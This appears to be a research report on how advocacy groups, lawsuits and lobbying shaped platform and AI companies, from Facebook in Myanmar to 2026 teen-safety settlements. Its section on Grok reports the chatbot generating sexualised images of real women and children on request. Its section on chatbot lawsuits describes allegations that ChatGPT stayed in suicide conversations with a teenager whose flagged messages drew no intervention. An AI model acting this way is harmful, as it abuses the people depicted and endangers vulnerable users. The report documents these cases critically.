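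Zuckerberg apologised by email the next day, listing dozens of new Burmese-language reviewers and a product team for Myanmar. These steps must have begun before the letter, because a company can't hire dozens of people overnight. Victoire Rio, one of the activists he replied to, told Roose and Mozur that much of what Facebook had been doing was "cosmetic". The groups wrote back asking how many Burmese-speaking reviewers Facebook had, how many accounts it had taken down and how long it took to answer a report.

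The company soon published some of this. The table combines figures from NDTV's *Facebook says it was too slow to fight hate speech in Myanmar*, Su's *Update on Myanmar* (2018) and Warofka's *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* (2018). Su and Warofka were Facebook managers.

| Period | Reviewers who read Burmese | Share of removed hate speech that Facebook found before users reported it |
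|---|---|---|
| Early 2015 | 2 | Not given |
| October to December 2017 | Not given | 13% |
| April to June 2018 | Over 60 | 52% |
| July to September 2018 | 99 (by November) | 63% |

Neither manager gave a response time. The period of the biggest increase, from 13 to 52 per cent, began before the letter and ended after it. Without a figure for January to March, nobody can tell how much of the increase came before the letter.

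Others were also pressing Facebook. A UN investigator had criticised the company in March, and Zuckerberg promised US senators more Burmese-language reviewers in April. On 15 August Reuters published *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (Stecklow, 2018), which identified over 1,000 posts, comments and images attacking the Rohingya and other Muslims. Su's update, which admitted that Facebook had been "too slow", came out the next day. Later that month Facebook banned 20 people and organisations, including the head of the army, citing a UN fact-finding mission as its evidence (Facebook, 2018).

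The groups' influence is easiest to see in a smaller step, the human rights assessment of Facebook's role in Myanmar, which Su wrote that local organisations had requested. Facebook paid the nonprofit Business for Social Responsibility to do the assessment and published its criticism of the company. The nonprofit interviewed 60 people in the country and concluded that before 2018 Facebook had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence.

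Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) gives later evidence on whether the improvements lasted. Between August 2025 and July 2026 the group collected 232 Facebook posts hateful enough for international law to allow or require restrictions. It left them alone for a month, during which Facebook or the posts' authors removed 132. It then reported the other 100 from ordinary accounts, and Facebook removed three. Facebook removed another 13 after appeals, which left 84 posts online, or 36 per cent of the original collection.

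Most refusals of reports arrived exactly 96 or 120 hours after submission, and most refusals of appeals after exactly 156 hours. Human Rights Myanmar suspects, but can't prove, that a system may have closed some of them at a deadline without anyone reading them. The results show that an ordinary report from Myanmar still achieves very little. The groups made the same complaint in 2018, when their messages were dealt with only because the groups had personal contacts with senior staff. Nobody ran the same test in 2018, so the results can't show whether moderation has improved since.

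### The advertising boycott

The boycott that preceded Facebook's ban on Holocaust denial began on 17 June 2020, three weeks after a police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis. The ADL, the NAACP, the racial justice group Color of Change and others asked companies to stop advertising on Facebook and Instagram during July. The NAACP's *#StopHate Coalition Responds to Facebook's Announcement about Disinformation and Political Misinformation* (2020) lists ten demands, including an executive with civil rights expertise, independent audits, refunds for advertisers whose ads had appeared beside removed content, and live help for people facing severe harassment.

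Stop Hate for Profit, the coalition that organised the Facebook advertising boycott, counted more than 1,100 participating companies, out of over nine million that advertised on the platform. According to estimates in *More than 1000 companies boycotted Facebook. Did it work?* (Hsu and Lutz, 2020), the 100 largest advertisers spent $221.4 million from 1 to 29 July, $30 million less than the $251.4 million spent by the previous year's top 100. That difference was about 0.14 per cent of Facebook's advertising revenue for the quarter, which rose 22 per cent from a year earlier to $21.2 billion (Facebook, 2020).

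Facebook's revenue might have grown even faster without the boycott. Devaux (2025), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, tried to measure the damage using data from a US skincare brand that kept advertising on Facebook and also bought ads from Microsoft. Devaux subtracted the change in the brand's Microsoft results during the boycott from the change in its Facebook results, which should cancel out anything that affected both, such as the pandemic. Relative to the Microsoft ads, the price of showing a Facebook ad 1,000 times fell by 49 per cent, and the share of viewers who clicked fell by 19 per cent. Both recovered after 19 August, when Facebook removed thousands of groups, pages and accounts that it linked to hate and conspiracy theories.

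Devaux credits the removals, but the boycotters were coming back at the same time. One agency told Hsu and Lutz that four in five of its boycotting clients planned to return in August. The estimates are also inconsistent. If views cost half as much and a fifth fewer of them lead to a click, each click should cost about 37 per cent less, but Devaux reports that clicks became much more expensive. One brand also can't represent nine million advertisers, and Facebook could hardly have had such a good quarter if prices had halved everywhere.

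The organisers declared victory at the end of July. They listed a senior civil rights post, a team to study racial bias in algorithms, the release of a critical civil rights audit, a promised independent audit of hate speech and action against the extremist Boogaloo movement, and claimed that without the campaign "none of this would have happened". The claim is plausible for most of these items but wrong about the civil rights audit, which had been running for two years and had already published two reports. Zuckerberg had also promised to reconsider the rules on voter suppression and incitement on 5 June, before the campaign began. The table follows four of the demands.

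| Demand, June 2020 | Facebook's response in 2020 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| A top executive with civil rights expertise | Promised a vice president for civil rights | The head of the civil rights team left in January 2025 |
| Regular independent audits of hate and misinformation | Promised an independent audit | One published assessment |
| Removal of white supremacist, militia and Holocaust denial groups | Removed Boogaloo groups and, in August, thousands of others; banned Holocaust denial in October | Much weaker enforcement from January 2025 |
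| An end to politicians' exemption from the rules | Labels on rule-breaking posts that stay up as "newsworthy" | Meta ended US fact-checking altogether in 2025 |

Zuckerberg told staff that a threat to a small share of Facebook's revenue would not make it change its policies. Hill (2025), in *Stop hate for profit*, thinks the boycott still mattered because it added to the public criticism behind the changes. Hill interviewed participants and read over 100 documents, and found that Facebook also had an answer for advertisers. It belonged to the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), which large advertisers had set up with the platforms in 2019 to keep ads away from unsuitable content, and it could cite the alliance's standards as proof of responsibility without meeting the civil rights groups' demands. The standards treated hate speech as a risk to brands and did not mention fighting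 racism.

Few companies stayed away for long. Fortune (2021) found that Clorox and Adidas, both former boycotters, were buying ads on Facebook again in 2021, even after weeks of damaging stories about Facebook. Nearly all the companies Fortune approached declined to comment or did not reply.

### Facebook's civil rights audit

The audit was a slower and friendlier form of pressure. Civil rights groups and some members of Congress had pushed for it, and in May 2018 Facebook brought in Laura Murphy, a civil rights advocate, who worked with lawyers led by Megan Cacace. They consulted more than 100 organisations. Facebook had not committed to publishing anything, and Murphy credits pressure from advocates for its change of mind. The final report, *Facebook's Civil Rights Audit* (Murphy and Cacace, 2020), appeared on 8 July 2020, during the boycott.

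The auditors credit Facebook with banning praise of white nationalism, widening its rules on voter suppression and prohibiting calls to harass people. They also credit it with stopping US advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, gender or zip code. That change came from a legal settlement in March 2019, which was binding, unlike the auditors' recommendations.

The auditors had the least influence on decisions that reached the top of the company. In September 2019 Facebook announced that it would exempt politicians from fact-checking. In May 2020 it left up three posts by President Trump despite the auditors' strong objections. The auditors considered two of the posts voter suppression and the third a danger to protesters. They judged that the people who decided had not properly sought civil rights expertise.

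Both the auditors and the boycotters list the vice presidency among their achievements. Civil rights groups had been asking Zuckerberg and Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, for permanent civil rights staff since the summer of 2019. Facebook agreed about a year later, within three weeks of the call for a boycott. Probably the auditors had worked out what to ask for and the boycott made it urgent, much as with the ban on Holocaust denial.

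### Twitter's Trust and Safety Council

Twitter set up its Trust and Safety Council in February 2016, with more than 40 organisations and experts on subjects such as child safety, suicide and hate speech. The company consulted them about products and rules but made every decision itself. In 2019 some members wrote to Twitter's leaders to complain that the company was ignoring them.

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and promised a new council with diverse views. He said he would not make major content decisions or restore banned accounts before it met. It never met, and in November he restored Donald Trump's account after a poll of users. Three members of Twitter's existing advisory council resigned on 8 December, saying that users' safety was getting worse. Four days later, shortly before a scheduled meeting, Twitter emailed the remaining members, about 100 groups and individuals,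 to say that it had dissolved the council.

The council's early years are hard to assess, because Twitter could take advice without acknowledging it and members could not tell what would have happened without them. Its end is easier to explain, since no contract or law protected it and a new owner could abolish it by email.

### Meta's decision of January 2025

Meta began paying independent organisations to check viral claims in December 2016. If a fact-checker rated a post false, Meta labelled it and showed it to fewer people. On 7 January 2025 Meta announced it would end the arrangement in the United States and loosen its rules on hateful conduct. Within days it was also dropping its diversity programmes, as ABA Journal's *Meta to end DEI programs citing changing legal and policy landscape* reports. Zuckerberg said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased. They replied that they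 had only rated posts, and that Meta had decided what to do about them. The US programme stopped that April, and Meta replaced it with notes that users write and rate.

Meta kept its fact-checkers in other countries, saying it was starting with the United States. A sudden exit would have been riskier in the EU, because the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks such as disinformation.

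Many fact-checking organisations relied on Meta as their largest source of income. The contracts paid for staff and gave the fact-checkers' verdicts a direct effect on what people saw, but they also let Meta set the limits of the work, as it did when it exempted politicians from fact-checking in 2019. When the American contracts ended, those partners lost both the income and the influence. Taking the money had also exposed them to attacks from critics of Meta's moderation, although they had no control over the penalties Meta applied to posts.

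The Meta Civil Rights Advisory Group (2025), a panel of outside experts, wrote that Meta had not consulted it about either change. National Urban League's *Meta's Retreat From Civil Rights is a Betrayal of Trust and Progress* (2025) confirms that members had no warning. Axios (2025) reported that Roy Austin, who had built Meta's civil rights team from 2021, announced his departure the same week. By April the NAACP Legal Defense Fund had left the panel after nearly a decade of engagement with the company, according to Capacity Media's *Meta slammed over DEI and moderation cuts* (2025).

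Human Rights Myanmar compiled Meta's own figures on the effect. Facebook removed 12.2 million pieces of hateful content worldwide in the second half of 2024 and 2.5 million in the second half of 2025. The share Facebook found before anyone reported it fell from 95 per cent to between 66 and 74 per cent. These figures imply that removals following a user's report stayed at roughly 600,000 to 850,000, while removals that Facebook initiated fell from about 11.6 million to under 2 million. Almost the whole drop came from Facebook searching less, or searching for a narrower range of content. The figures don't measure how much hateful material people then saw, because narrower rules and fewer mistaken removals would also reduce the count.

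In December 2025 three US senators (Lujan, Rosen and Heinrich, 2025) wrote to Meta about a nearly fivefold increase in antisemitic behaviour on its platforms, which they connected to the January changes. The timing fits their explanation, but a rise over a few months on one company's platforms could have other causes, such as events in the Middle East.

### Retaliation against campaigners

Campaigns against platforms have also provoked counter-campaigns. Hill describes conservative outlets publishing personal details of activists from Sleeping Giants, which had pressed companies to stop advertising on far-right sites. The chairman of the US House Judiciary Committee then accused GARM of breaking competition law by coordinating its members against disfavoured content. In August 2024 Musk's company, by then renamed X, sued GARM's parent body and several large advertisers on similar grounds.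 The parent body suspended GARM within days, before any court had considered the claim. X also sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had published critical research on the platform, but a federal judge dismissed that suit in March 2024, finding that X was trying to punish the group for its speech.

In December 2025 the US State Department barred five Europeans from the country. They were Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act; Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate; Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index; and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon, who lead HateAid, the German group that tested platforms' complaints procedures. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused them of organised efforts to coerce American platforms into suppressing American opinions. HateAid called the ban an act of repression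 meant to silence critics, and the European Commission defended the EU's right to regulate companies that operate there.

The government relied on a provision of immigration law that lets the secretary of state exclude foreigners whose presence could seriously harm US foreign policy. Ahmed, a permanent resident with an American family, sued on free speech grounds, and on 25 December a federal judge temporarily barred the government from detaining him. The order protected only Ahmed. The others lived abroad, and people refused entry from abroad have far weaker grounds to challenge the decision in American courts.

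Hill's study gives one reason these measures may work even when they are legally doubtful. Advertisers and small charities have to pay lawyers and worry about travel long before a judge rules, and GARM closed without losing a case.

### Sexualised images made by Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by Musk's company xAI and built into X. In August 2025 the Consumer Federation of America and other groups asked US authorities to investigate its image generator, which had a "spicy" setting for sexual content. xAI kept the feature. In late December users began asking Grok, in public replies, to undress women and sometimes children in photographs that other people had posted, and it often produced the images.

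This time X acted within about three weeks. On 9 January 2026 it limited image generation on the platform to paying subscribers. Critics said this turned abuse into a premium service. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes, and that X would block such requests where they were illegal.

In those few days Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom and California's attorney general each opened an investigation. A coalition of 28 advocacy groups asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores, but its letters also came out on 14 January, so they are unlikely to have caused the change. The best-known figure from a campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, appeared a week after the change. Women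 who posted about what had happened to them, journalists who reported it, and governments that could block the service had more to do with the timing. In early February Reuters reporters could still get Grok to make sexualised images of people when they told it those people had not consented.

Groups had warned about the product five months earlier, when it was new. The early warning did not help, because nobody with power over xAI was ready to act yet.

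### Advisory councils at AI companies

OpenAI announced an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025, after a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide had drawn attention to how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. Its eight members study subjects such as child development and mental health. OpenAI asked them to help define healthy interactions with AI, but said it remained responsible for its own decisions. On the same day, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December.

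According to the Wall Street Journal, the council's members unanimously opposed the plan when they met OpenAI in January 2026, fearing that users would become emotionally dependent and that minors would get past the age checks. OpenAI went on preparing the feature, postponed it more than once and put it on hold in March. Staff and investors had objected too, so it is unclear from the dates whether the council's opinion was decisive.

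The council could not have stopped the release. In September 2024 OpenAI had given the power to delay model launches to a safety committee of its board. Outside experts on such a committee have legal duties to the company and access to its internal tests, while members of the well-being council see only what OpenAI chooses to show them, and their only recourse is to resign publicly.

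## Court cases brought by schools and families

Twitter and OpenAI could ignore their advisory councils without legal consequences, but a court can make a company hand over internal documents, pay damages and change its product. Schools sued only after trying lessons and then phone restrictions, neither of which needed the companies' agreement.

### Lessons and phone bans

Media literacy lessons teach pupils to question what they see and who made it. Jeong, Cho and Hwang (2012) combined 51 studies of these lessons in *Media Literacy Interventions* and found an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a typical pupil from the 50th to about the 64th percentile on the outcomes tested. In *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment* (2020), Guess, Lerner, Lyons and colleagues showed people a few tips from Facebook on spotting false news. Americans became 26.5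 per cent better at telling mainstream headlines from false ones, but a sample in rural India did not improve.

Lessons like these help pupils judge posts but do little to stop phones from distracting them in class. Breathitt County School District, in rural Kentucky, installed a filter in 2016 to block social media on its network, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). From 2017, its superintendent spent about a fifth of his working time on problems related to social media. A former high school principal there estimated that her two assistants spent at least half of theirs on such problems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Giants to Pay $27 Million in School Suit Accord* (2026).

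School filters don't affect phones that use mobile data, so many schools banned phones. *Ill Communication* (Beland and Murphy, 2016) compared exam results before and after bans at 91 schools in four English cities. Scores rose by 0.064 standard deviations, or about two and a half percentiles for an average pupil. The lowest achievers gained 0.14 standard deviations and the highest gained nothing. A similar study, *The impact of banning mobile phones in Swedish secondary schools* (Kessel, Hardardottir and Tyrefors, 2020), found no gain. The best-controlled evidence comes from *Removing Phones from Classrooms Improves Academic Performance* (Sungu, Choudhury and Bjerre-Nielsen, 2025), a randomised trial with nearly 17,000 college students in India. Collecting phones before class raised grades by 0.086 standard deviations, though schoolchildren may respond differently.

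Bans can also have drawbacks. In *The Impact of Cellphone Bans in Schools on Student Outcomes* (2025), Figlio and Özek found that suspensions in Florida rose in the first year of the ban, especially among Black students, and that test scores improved only in the second.

*School phone policies and their association with mental wellbeing* (Goodyear, Randhawa, Adab and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 English schools that restricted phones with 10 that allowed them. Pupils at the stricter schools used their phones less during the school day but not less overall, and their wellbeing was no better. Schools with worse problems may have been quicker to impose a ban, which would hide some benefit. But a ban doesn't change the social media products that pupils go back to after school.

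### What the plaintiffs claim

Seattle's public schools sued the main social media companies in January 2023, and Breathitt County sued later that year. By May 2026 individuals, school districts and state attorneys general had filed more than 6,000 suits. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers handles the federal cases in Oakland, and a state court in Los Angeles handles many of the families' cases. The courts can't try thousands of cases one by one, so they begin with a few test cases, known as bellwethers, whose results help both sides estimate what the rest are worth. The federal court chose six school districts, which AEI lists as Breathitt, Charleston, DeKalb, Harford, Irvington and Tucson.

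Families want compensation for a child's illness or death, while school districts want to recover their own costs, mostly for counselling and staff time. The districts rely on two old legal claims, negligence and public nuisance. Negligence means that a company failed to take reasonable care and caused harm. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the whole community shares, such as public health, and a court can order those responsible to pay to remedy it. States and cities also made public nuisance claims against opioid manufacturers, with mixed results. Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment in 2021 because it thought the state had stretched public nuisance law too far.

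The plaintiffs are suing over the platforms' design because a 1996 law, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, protects companies from liability for what their users post. A school can't sue Instagram over a cruel comment or a dangerous challenge, but it can try to sue over features that keep children on the app whatever the posts contain, such as endless scrolling and videos that play automatically.

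Gonzalez Rogers accepted only part of this argument. She ruled that Section 230 and the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred many of the districts' complaints, including some of the most obvious ones. The table compares her ruling with the changes Meta later accepted in a settlement with most US states, as the California Attorney General's office describes them in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

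| Alleged defect | Could school districts sue over it? | Meta's settlement with the states, for users under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak age checks | Yes | Checks to detect under-18s and remove under-13s |
| Weak parental controls | Yes | Better tools for parents |
| Filters that change a user's appearance | Yes | No cosmetic surgery filters |
| No default limit on time | No | Two hours a day unless a parent lifts the limit |
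| No block on use at night | No | Midnight to 6 a.m. unless a parent lifts the block |
| Notifications timed to encourage addiction | No | None by default at night or in school hours |
| Algorithms that promote addictive use | No | Option of a feed without personalisation |

The states had sued under consumer protection and children's privacy laws, so a ruling on the districts' claims did not bind them. Still, the bottom half of the table shows why a settlement can achieve more than a victory in court, since Meta could agree to things that the districts could not have won on their own claims.

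Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues against the whole approach. It holds that deciding what to show next is an editorial decision about other people's speech, and that calling it a design defect removes most of Section 230's protection without repealing the law. Gonzalez Rogers's list partly answers this objection because it excludes the recommendation algorithms. But the exclusion also makes the districts' task harder, since they must show that a defect such as weak parental controls caused the damage, rather than the algorithms or the posts.

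Digital rights groups are divided over these cases. In August 2026 a federal appeals court refused to hear the companies' early appeal on Section 230, so more than 3,000 federal suits can go ahead, according to Insurance Journal's *Appeals Court* (2026). The privacy group EPIC had filed a brief supporting the plaintiffs and welcomed the decision, but noted in *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) that the judges avoided the main question. EFF warned that services facing the cost of long lawsuits will delete lawful posts in response to baseless threats, or stop hosting speech altogether. So far no appeals court has decided in these cases whether Section 230 allows claims about design.

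The companies also argued that Breathitt had sued too late. Kentucky allows one year for negligence claims and five for public nuisance, and the district's troubles began in the 2015–16 school year. Gonzalez Rogers rejected the argument because the superintendent could have dealt with social media content without knowing about defects in the product. Secrecy about a design can therefore give outsiders more time to sue over it.

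### Verdicts and settlements in 2026

A Los Angeles jury decided the first injury case on 25 March. The plaintiff, known as K.G.M. or Kaley, was 20 and had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. The jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) before finding Meta and Google negligent and awarding $6 million, with Meta to pay 70 per cent. Snap and TikTok had settled before the trial but, according to Tech Policy Press, remained defendants in the other cases in the same group.

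Matthew Bergman, whose law firm represents more than 1,000 plaintiffs, told Education Week (2026) that nobody had expected the cases to reach trial when the firm began four years earlier. The verdict against Meta and Google is weaker evidence about social media in general, because the jurors had to decide only whether it was a "substantial factor" in one person's illness. The companies pointed to records of abuse at home and to a therapist who had never listed social media as a factor (Michigan Public, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026). The trial judge refused in June to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed the next month (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict*, 2026).

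New Mexico's attorney general did better with a different claim. A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms. In August, a judge ordered it to pay $567 million, mostly to fund treatment for young people, according to the Associated Press's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026).

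In May, Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube settled with Breathitt County's school district for about $27 million, before the case went to trial. Meta paid $9 million, Snap and TikTok $8 million each, and YouTube just over $2 million. The district had asked for more than $60 million, but the settlement was larger than its annual budget of $25 million. The companies had chosen Breathitt as the first test case, so their decision to settle surprised many of the plaintiffs' lawyers. More than 1,300 other districts have cases waiting, and the next trial, over Tucson's schools, is due in February 2027. If each district settled for the same amount, the total would be about $35 billion, though many are much larger than Breathitt.

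Individual plaintiffs have also settled or dropped their cases. In July, a Florida teenager dropped a case against Meta days before trial, after the other three companies had settled (Constantin, 2026, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*). Meta settled with a teenage plaintiff during the next trial (Claims Journal, 2026, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial*). On 2 November, Snap settled with two teenage plaintiffs (Reuters, 2026, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*). Alphabet and TikTok had also settled (CBS News, 2026, *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial*).

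The states' settlement with Meta was by far the largest. Eight days into a trial, on 26 August, Gonzalez Rogers signed a judgment that gives Meta six months to change its products and ten years to pay up to $17.2 billion, according to PPC Land (2026). About $12.7 billion is guaranteed, and Meta will owe the rest if TikTok, Snap and YouTube adopt similar measures and the larger platforms agree to comparable payments, according to The Star's *What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026). The time limits for teenagers would then also tighten to one hour a day for each app.

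Meta (2026) nevertheless called on TikTok and YouTube to join. This makes commercial sense if Meta expects teenagers who reach their limit on Instagram to move to a rival. Florida did not join the deal, and its attorney general called the sum "peanuts", according to Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*. PBS puts Meta's 2025 revenue at $201 billion, so the guaranteed payments come to less than two and a half days' revenue a year.

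The changes to the product may matter more. Meta must respond to 90 per cent of teenagers' reports about harmful content within six hours. In 2024, at least half the cases from its Trusted Partners took longer than six hours to resolve, although responding to a report may not mean resolving it. An independent auditor will have wide access to the company and may take concerns to the attorneys general, whereas Facebook's civil rights auditors could only publish recommendations.

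Schools and families mostly got money. Breathitt also got a promise from YouTube to train teachers to make better use of YouTube. The design changes came from the state governments' settlement with Meta, which does not directly affect the other suits, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). EPIC credits the settlement to years of pressure from advocates and families as well as to the attorneys general. That is plausible, because the families' verdict in March showed Meta what a jury might do. But the states had sued in 2023, and several other trials were also putting pressure on Meta to settle.

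### Internal documents

In a lawsuit, each side can demand the other's records, a process called discovery. Outside researchers can measure how much teenagers use an app and how they feel, but they can't see what the company knew or intended, and a jury needs that evidence to decide whether the company was careless.

The Breathitt order quotes a Meta employee in 2015 who had heard from teenagers that teachers would notice them using a feature in class. The employee concluded that the company should "optimize for" sneaking a look at a phone under the desk in chemistry. Snap found that users added 47 per cent more friends from group chats in the back-to-school months, and that the surge helped keep them active for the rest of the year. After children under 13 admitted at a Parent Teacher Association (PTA) event that they had lied about their age, TikTok executives wanted a quick review so they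 could talk to their PTA contacts. Those contacts were part of TikTok's public relations, so the example should interest any institution that partners with a platform.

The Los Angeles jury saw an argument in a Meta document that, to "win big with teens", the company had to attract them as "tweens". According to a second document, which contained a figure no outside survey could have produced, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although the minimum age was 13.

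Discovery can also turn up a company's unpublished research. In November 2025 a brief for the school districts described a 2020 Meta project in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project and later called its method flawed. Outside economists had already found something similar. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks and measured a gain in wellbeing of 0.09 standard deviations. The brief added evidence that Meta had seen such a result too.

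Lawyers choose these documents because they are damaging, searching a huge collection for a few dozen lines. A joke with a smiley face, such as the chemistry remark, does not prove that anybody built the feature. Company lawyers also choose what to show, which is how the jury heard about the therapist's notes. The Breathitt order is an especially one-sided summary of the facts because, when a company asks a judge to end a case before trial, the judge has to read the evidence in the way most favourable to the other side.

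A 2021 leak shows how much an accurate excerpt can leave out. The Wall Street Journal published an internal Instagram slide stating that the app made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied, also accurately, that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues, and that on 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, girls who struggled with them said more often that Instagram helped than that it made things worse.

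Judges' rulings and settlements also determine what the public sees. Gonzalez Rogers refused most requests to keep material in the Breathitt case secret, and generally would not seal business documents more than three years old. But when a case settles before trial, no witness has to explain the documents under oath. Snap and TikTok settled with K.G.M. on confidential terms. The terms of the Breathitt settlement became public only because the school district is a public body subject to Kentucky's open records law.

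### Suits over chatbots

Families began suing AI companies much sooner after the products appeared than they had with social media. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, sued Character.AI and Google in Florida in October 2024, about two years after Character.AI opened to the public. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Both suits claimed wrongful death, negligence and product liability (the law on defective goods). Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in California by November 2025.

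Section 230 protects AI companies much less than social media platforms, because it shields a company only from liability for information "provided by another information content provider". A user who posts something cruel on Instagram is that other provider, but a chatbot's words come from the company's own model. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have both said that it does not cover generative AI, and Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested much the same during a hearing in 2023. A company could argue that its model learned from other people's text and responds to the user's prompt, but that argument is weaker than a platform's because nobody else wrote the chatbot's answer.

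Character.AI instead argued that the First Amendment gave its users a right to receive the chatbot's speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's case proceed. She was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, and she allowed product liability claims about the app's design. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no higher court reviewed her reasoning.

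The companies changed their products soon after some of the filings.

| Suit | Product change | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia against Character.AI, 22 October 2024 | New safety measures, including pop-ups that direct users to a suicide helpline, 22 October 2024 | Same day |
| Texas families against Character.AI, 9 December 2024 | Separate model for users under 18, 12 December 2024 | 3 days |
| Raine against OpenAI, 26 August 2025 | Parental controls in ChatGPT, 29 September 2025 | About 5 weeks |
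| Garcia and later suits against Character.AI | End of open-ended chats for under-18s, announced 29 October 2025 | About a year from the first suit |

Character.AI must have been working on the early measures before it was sued, because no company builds a separate model in three days. The suits may have determined when it announced those measures. The decision to end teenagers' open-ended chats cost the company more, and it came a day after two US senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. Even so, the gaps between lawsuits and product changes are far shorter than in the social media cases, where school districts began suing in 2023 and the large design changes came in 2026.

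The Raines' lawyers also used OpenAI's behaviour documents as evidence. Their amended complaint alleges that OpenAI once told its model to refuse conversations about suicide, told it in 2024 to stay in those conversations, and loosened the instructions again in 2025. They allege that OpenAI's own software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, but no one stepped in. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, saying that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the terms of use.

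Both sides took their figures from the chat records. That is a large advantage over K.G.M.'s case, in which the jury had to infer what years of scrolling had done to her. The behaviour documents also help, because a plaintiff can compare what the company told its model to do with what the model wrote. But companies may respond by publishing vaguer documents.

### The teachers' academy

The American Federation of Teachers took a different route with the AI developers, announcing an academy with them in July 2025. The academy has $23 million for its first five years. Microsoft promised $12.5 million of that, OpenAI $10 million, partly in technical help, and Anthropic $500,000 for the first year. The total comes to less than $60 each for 400,000 teachers. The Breathitt school district, which has a budget of $25 million, got more from its settlement.

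Randi Weingarten, the union's president, defends the academy as a way to put teachers in charge. Teachers will encounter these products in class whatever the union does, and without the academy most of their training might come from the companies' sales staff. The union also keeps control of the course content.

Even a fully independent course can enlarge its funders' market, because a teacher who learns to plan lessons with a chatbot is likely to keep using one. Meta's American fact-checkers also controlled their own verdicts, but that did not protect their contracts. A union that depends on the same companies for its training programme may find it harder to support a member's lawsuit against them, although nothing suggests the union has held back so far.

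The announced terms cover money, technical support and training. They give teachers no vote on the document that sets out how a model should behave, no access to test results before a model is released, and no right to a reply when they report a fault. If pupils ask a chatbot for a hint and it does their homework instead, a teacher who notices can tell a company representative visiting the academy, and the company can decide whether to act.

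## Records of lobbying and law-making

Many of the same groups also lobby, because a company can end a training academy or an advisory council whenever it likes but cannot cancel a law. Lobbying leaves better evidence than private talks with companies, since governments publish consultation responses, successive drafts of laws and sometimes lists of meetings.

### How researchers trace influence on a law

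Researchers usually compare an organisation's demands with each draft of a law to see when the organisation's wording, or something close to it, first appears. Lists of meetings show who had access to officials, but not what anyone said. Interviews can reveal what was said, but lobbyists tend to overstate their success, and officials like to think they made up their own minds.

A law that matches a group's demand doesn't prove that the demand had any effect. The government may have wanted the same thing already. Groups also learn which requests have a chance and drop the others, so a timid group can get everything it asked for. A much stronger lobby may have made the same request for its own reasons. Digital rights groups and large platforms both wanted the Digital Services Act to limit platforms' liability for what users post. The groups feared that companies would otherwise delete lawful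 speech to avoid lawsuits, and the companies wanted to avoid the lawsuits. Two of the five people Siapera and Farries interviewed complained that platforms had borrowed their organisations' arguments, and one organisation had to ask a large platform to stop claiming that they agreed. Anyone who only compared the groups' demands with the law would credit them with a result that the companies had also paid lobbyists to get.

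Influence can also leave no trace. If a group persuades lawmakers to drop a bad amendment, the article reads exactly as it did before.

### What digital rights groups won and lost in the DSA

The European Commission proposed the DSA in December 2020, and the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a text in April 2022. Industry had far more access and money than its critics. In *The Lobby Network* (2021), the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl counted 612 companies and associations that together spent over €97 million a year lobbying the EU on digital policy. About three quarters of the roughly 270 meetings Commission officials held on the DSA and its companion law on competition were with industry.

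The table sets some of the main demands of EDRi, the network of digital rights groups, and its allies beside the law.

| Demand | Final text |
|---|---|
| No duty on platforms to monitor everything users post | Kept, as in EU law since 2000 |
| Reasons and a right of appeal for users whose posts platforms remove | Included, with out-of-court dispute bodies |
| An end to advertising based on tracking people | Banned only for minors and for sensitive data such as health or religion |
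| No recommendations based on profiling unless the user chooses them | Very large platforms must offer one alternative without profiling |
| Anonymous use of services where feasible | Parliament voted for it in January 2022, but negotiators left it out |

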